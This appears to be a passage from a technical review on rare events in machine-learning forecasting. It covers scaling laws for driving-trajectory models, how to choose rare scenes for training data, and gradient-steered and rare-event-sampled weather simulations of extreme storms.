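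The researchers cut the recordings into 541 million examples, each with five seconds of past and eleven of future. The average loss fell as a power law of the computation C used in training:

$$L\propto C^{-\alpha}.$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each time. With more computation, it was best to increase the number of parameters 1.5 times as fast as the number of examples. The best number of parameters grew as computation to the power 0.63, so with ten times the computation, the best model is about 4.3 times as large. If the ratio of 1.5 refers to these powers, the best dataset is about 2.6 times as large.

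For the same amount of training computation, the best language model is about 50 times as large as the best driving model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is at least partly because driving data are so repetitive that a model needs many examples to learn the less common behaviours. Their explanation would fit the evidence that large forecasters lack examples more than capacity, but the comparison doesn't test it.

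The power law doesn't show how much rare cases improved, because it describes the average loss over all examples. This average reflects rare behaviour better than displacement error does. The models choose each movement from a fixed list, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the movement that occurred. Suppose the usual movement occurs 99% of the time and the models always give it a probability of 0.9, while they give the unusual movement 0.001. The usual movement then contributes 0.104 to the average loss and the unusual one 0.069, or 40% of the total. But a fall in that total could come from either movement. The study also found that larger models forecast and drive better in simulation, but its research questions don't cover rare cases.

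The result for SAML with half its training data is more informative on this point, although it comes from a far smaller dataset, nuScenes. Halving the data raised the final error by 9% over all cases and by 31% on each model's worst 1%. That 1% contains few cases, and they may differ between the two models. Still, we would expect this result if a model can learn common behaviour from few examples but needs every available example of rare behaviour.

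### Which scenes to add

Random recording yields few rare scenes. For WOD-E2E, Waymo needed to record more than 3,000 miles for each mile of unusual driving. Selecting scenes makes the dataset smaller and reduces the compute needed for training, but it doesn't reduce the driving required, and it changes how common each behaviour appears to be.

The best test would add randomly chosen real scenes to one copy of a training set and the same number of rare real scenes to another, then compare the resulting models' errors on rare and ordinary cases. GALTraj comes close to this, using generated scenes and the same number of examples per epoch for each training method. Generating ordinary futures for the difficult scenes reduced value-at-risk by 6%, and the full method, which preserved the rare manoeuvres, reduced it by 28%. Resampling real rare scenes reduced it by 5% but raised the average error.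 These results favour adding new rare scenes over repeating existing ones.

More varied training data can also help, even when the amount stays the same, as Uselis and colleagues found with images. Recording another million hours on the same commuter routes may therefore improve a fleet's forecasting model less than you would expect from the amount of data.

### Steering a simulation into a rare storm

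Weather researchers can't collect more observations of Category 5 hurricanes on demand, but they can simulate them. An ordinary simulation produces extreme storms about as rarely as the atmosphere does, so researchers have to steer it towards them.

Hakim and Agrawal did this when they turned Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy. Write x₀ for the starting weather, x_T for the forecast after T steps, and J for a measure of how far that forecast is from the desired storm. Their weather model is differentiable, so the chain rule can carry the effect of each change back through the steps:

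$$\nabla_{x_0}J=\left(\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_0}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right)^{\!\top}\cdots\left(\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_{T-1}}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_T}J.$$

Gradient descent then changes the starting weather slightly in the direction that lowers J,

$$x_0\leftarrow x_0-\eta\,\nabla_{x_0}J,$$

runs the forecast again and repeats. Training a network uses the same procedure, except that it adjusts the model's parameters and leaves the input alone.

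Small initial changes can be enough because the atmosphere amplifies them. If a shift in a storm's position doubles every day, it grows 32-fold over five days, so a 20 km shift at the start can move the storm 640 km west by the end. The gradient shows where to apply the change and in which direction.

The search has two weaknesses as a source of training data. It doesn't show how probable the storm is, and the storm may be a model error rather than something that could happen, because a search for extreme outputs will readily find inputs for which the model exaggerates. Running the altered starting state in a physics-based model would catch many of these errors, but not those that both models share.

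Rare-event sampling can address both problems by combining a learned model with a physical one. Researchers start many runs of the physical model and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they drop the runs that seem unlikely to become extreme and replace them with slightly altered copies of the promising ones. They use the learned model to identify the promising runs because it can forecast each one much faster than the physical model. The physical model still produces all the weather in the dataset.

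Suppose researchers keep a tenth of 100 runs at each of three stops and make ten copies of each survivor. Each final run then counts as one-thousandth of an ordinary run, and researchers can use these weights to estimate how often the event would occur. If the learned model picks the wrong runs, the estimate becomes less precise and the extra computation is wasted. But the learned model can't add a storm that the physical model could not produce.

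### Does training on simulated extremes help?

Selecting simulated runs for their extreme outcomes changes p(y | x), so a forecaster trained on them will raise too many false alarms. Training with the weights from rare-event sampling can correct this. But a storm found by gradient search has no such weight, and its starting state may look almost the same as one that led to ordinary weather.

The simulated storms also contain the errors of the model that produced them. If that model makes hurricanes too weak, as models trained on ERA5 tend to, a forecasting model trained on its output will learn to make them too weak as well.

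No published test appears to show that training a weather model on such simulated storms improves its forecasts of real ones. Researchers could test this by extending Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment. They could retrain the version of FourCastNet that had trained without strong cyclones, this time adding simulated ones, and run it on the same 20 real storms. If it then forecast that Hurricane Lee would intensify, the improvement could only have come from the simulated data.

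The driving scenes that GALTraj generated improved forecasts of real traffic. But they were variants of manoeuvres already in the recordings, so they added variety within known kinds of behaviour.

### Remedies tested on withheld kinds of event

The tests of GALTraj, AMD, SAML, *SAIL* and the ensemble all used the harder cases in an ordinary test set. The training data may therefore have included similar cases, so the results don't show how the methods would perform on a kind of behaviour missing from that data.

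Remedies tested on withheld or unfamiliar data have mostly had smaller or mixed effects. LongComp's modules and difficulty head slightly lowered the error on new combinations. Risk-weighted training on SafeShift reduced collisions in the withheld scenes but made MTR less accurate there. Describing paths and roads as polynomials reduced the loss of accuracy when models were tested on another dataset.

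FourCastNet had the largest success on a withheld kind of event, by generalising from real data on strong cyclones in other ocean basins. For driving, this suggests searching other cities' recordings for a missing manoeuvre before trying to generate synthetic examples.

Researchers could test the newer training methods in the same way without new recordings, because the SafeShift splits are public. They could train QCNet on the ordinary scenes with and without GALTraj, then compare the two models on the risky scenes. GALTraj could vary only the failures it found in the ordinary scenes, so the comparison would show whether training on those variations also helps in more dangerous scenes.
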